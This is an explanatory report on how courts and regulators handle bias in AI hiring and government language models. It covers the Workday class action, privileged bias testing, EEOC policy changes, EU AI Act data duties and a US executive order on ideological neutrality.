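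On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined.

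One of its arguments is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at both kinds of employer. If 2% of applicants got through without the feature and 1% with it, the feature would halve their chances, yet nearly all of them would report a rejection in both cases. Measuring the feature's effect would require the success rates for each group of applicants at both kinds of employer.

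Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the company says they did not.

### Tests that nobody else can see

The best evidence would be the results of Workday's own tests for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the test data. According to Maatman and colleagues, she found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to disclose the results.

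The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' records of applicants. Beeler refused to order Workday to provide them, because it has no right to obtain those records on demand. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This is sound advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is bad for calibrated trust, because a buyer who is told only that the seller tests for bias learns almost nothing about how the system's errors affect different groups. The maker of the hospital algorithm worked with outside researchers to correct it, but a company that followed the lawyers' advice might find a similar fault and never publish it.

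Confidentiality may also encourage testing, since a company that had to hand every result to its opponents might prefer not to test at all. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring a standard test and seeing the results itself, which is close to Mullainathan's call for trained auditors.

### Unequal results without intent

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that might do this, has moved in the opposite direction. It supported Mobley early in his case, using guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give less priority to disparate-impact cases. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close all its investigations of such claims.

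The law did not change, and applicants can still sue. But a private plaintiff usually knows only that she was rejected, while an agency can request records from an employer before anyone has proved anything. That power matters more for software than for a manager who makes an insulting remark in an interview, because there is no remark for a witness to remember when software has learned a prejudice from data.

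Some states have become stricter. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An applicant still has to show that the software treated her group worse.

Disparate-impact law is unusual because it applies regardless of where a bias comes from. Prejudiced managers, web text, a badly chosen target and a strict cut-off can all produce unequal results, and a case starts with those results. An employer can then defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. The law is less useful when a tool harms people without producing a measurable difference between groups. For example, candidates' names affected some of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, but neither race did better overall.

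### The European Union's duties on data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, aims to prevent bias before a system is used. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Providers of these systems must train and test them on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to do this, because comparing results across groups requires knowing who belongs to each group.

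These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, so the delay doesn't make it lawful for an employer to use a biased tool.

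The rules on data fit the view that bias enters mainly through what a system learns from. They would catch a tool trained mostly on records from one department, or a face dataset with few dark-skinned people. They work less well for the original hiring example, where the archive was representative, complete and free of clerical errors but still contained the managers' preference for men. The provider would have to find that preference under the separate duty to look for bias.

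The Act also requires providers to consider what their data is supposed to measure. A careful provider would have to ask whether cost is a good measure of illness, or a manager's invitation a good measure of ability. The drafters therefore saw that builders' choices matter as well as the data. But a skew can also grow later, when engineers compress a model, choose its temperature or set a cut-off. The Act's duties on risk management and accuracy may cover some of these later choices. However, it sets no maximum difference between groups, so providers have to judge what difference is acceptable. It also relies on human oversight, which works poorly when reviewers follow biased advice.

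An employer who starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can take on a provider's duties, because this use turns the chatbot into a high-risk system. But the employer has no access to the trillions of words the chatbot learned from, and so can't say whether they were representative. Testing the chatbot's decisions on paired CVs would be more practical than inspecting its training data.

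### Neutrality in US government AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on AI bias, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that US federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful about facts and politically neutral, and their developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

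The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it means, and says this includes manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output. For example, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, in pictures. On this view, bias comes mainly from developers who interfere with what a model would otherwise produce, so some corrections for bias are themselves bias.

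The appearance of tenth-century Vikings is fairly well known, so a developer who makes an image generator depict them differently has made it less accurate. Many of the chatbots in recent hiring audits favoured women and Black candidates, and one possible reason is that fine-tuning overcorrected for bias.

But removing a correction doesn't make a model neutral. Suppose 30% of the people in some profession are women, but an image generator shows women in only 10% of its pictures because it learned from skewed photographs and then favoured the most common result. Raising the share to 30% would make the pictures more accurate, while raising it to 50% would overshoot. An agency that objects to any deliberate change in how the sexes appear would reject both and keep the unintended 10%. An agency that gave priority to the order's demand for truthfulness would accept the 30%.

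Because the order's wording refers to intention, it leaves out most of the biases that models learn from text. No developer decided that GPT-4 should link pleasant words with "white". There is also no sign that Meta meant its chatbot to favour doing nothing in moral dilemmas, although fine-tuning seems to have caused this. The requirement to be truthful might cover a false statement about a group, but a stereotyped choice between two equally good candidates contains no false statement.

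The order also applies only to language models that the government buys. It does not cover a private employer's screening tool, or a classifier that an agency uses to flag benefit claims for fraud. Ordinary discrimination law covers those cases, but the federal government has stopped using it to investigate unequal results that nobody intended.

A developer may want to sell the same chatbot to a federal agency and a European employer. It may need to show the employer that it reduced a bias against women, and show the agency that it did not impose an ideology when it made that change. Measurements of the chatbot's accuracy for men and women before and after the change could serve as evidence for both. A developer that can only explain where the bias came from would have trouble satisfying either buyer.
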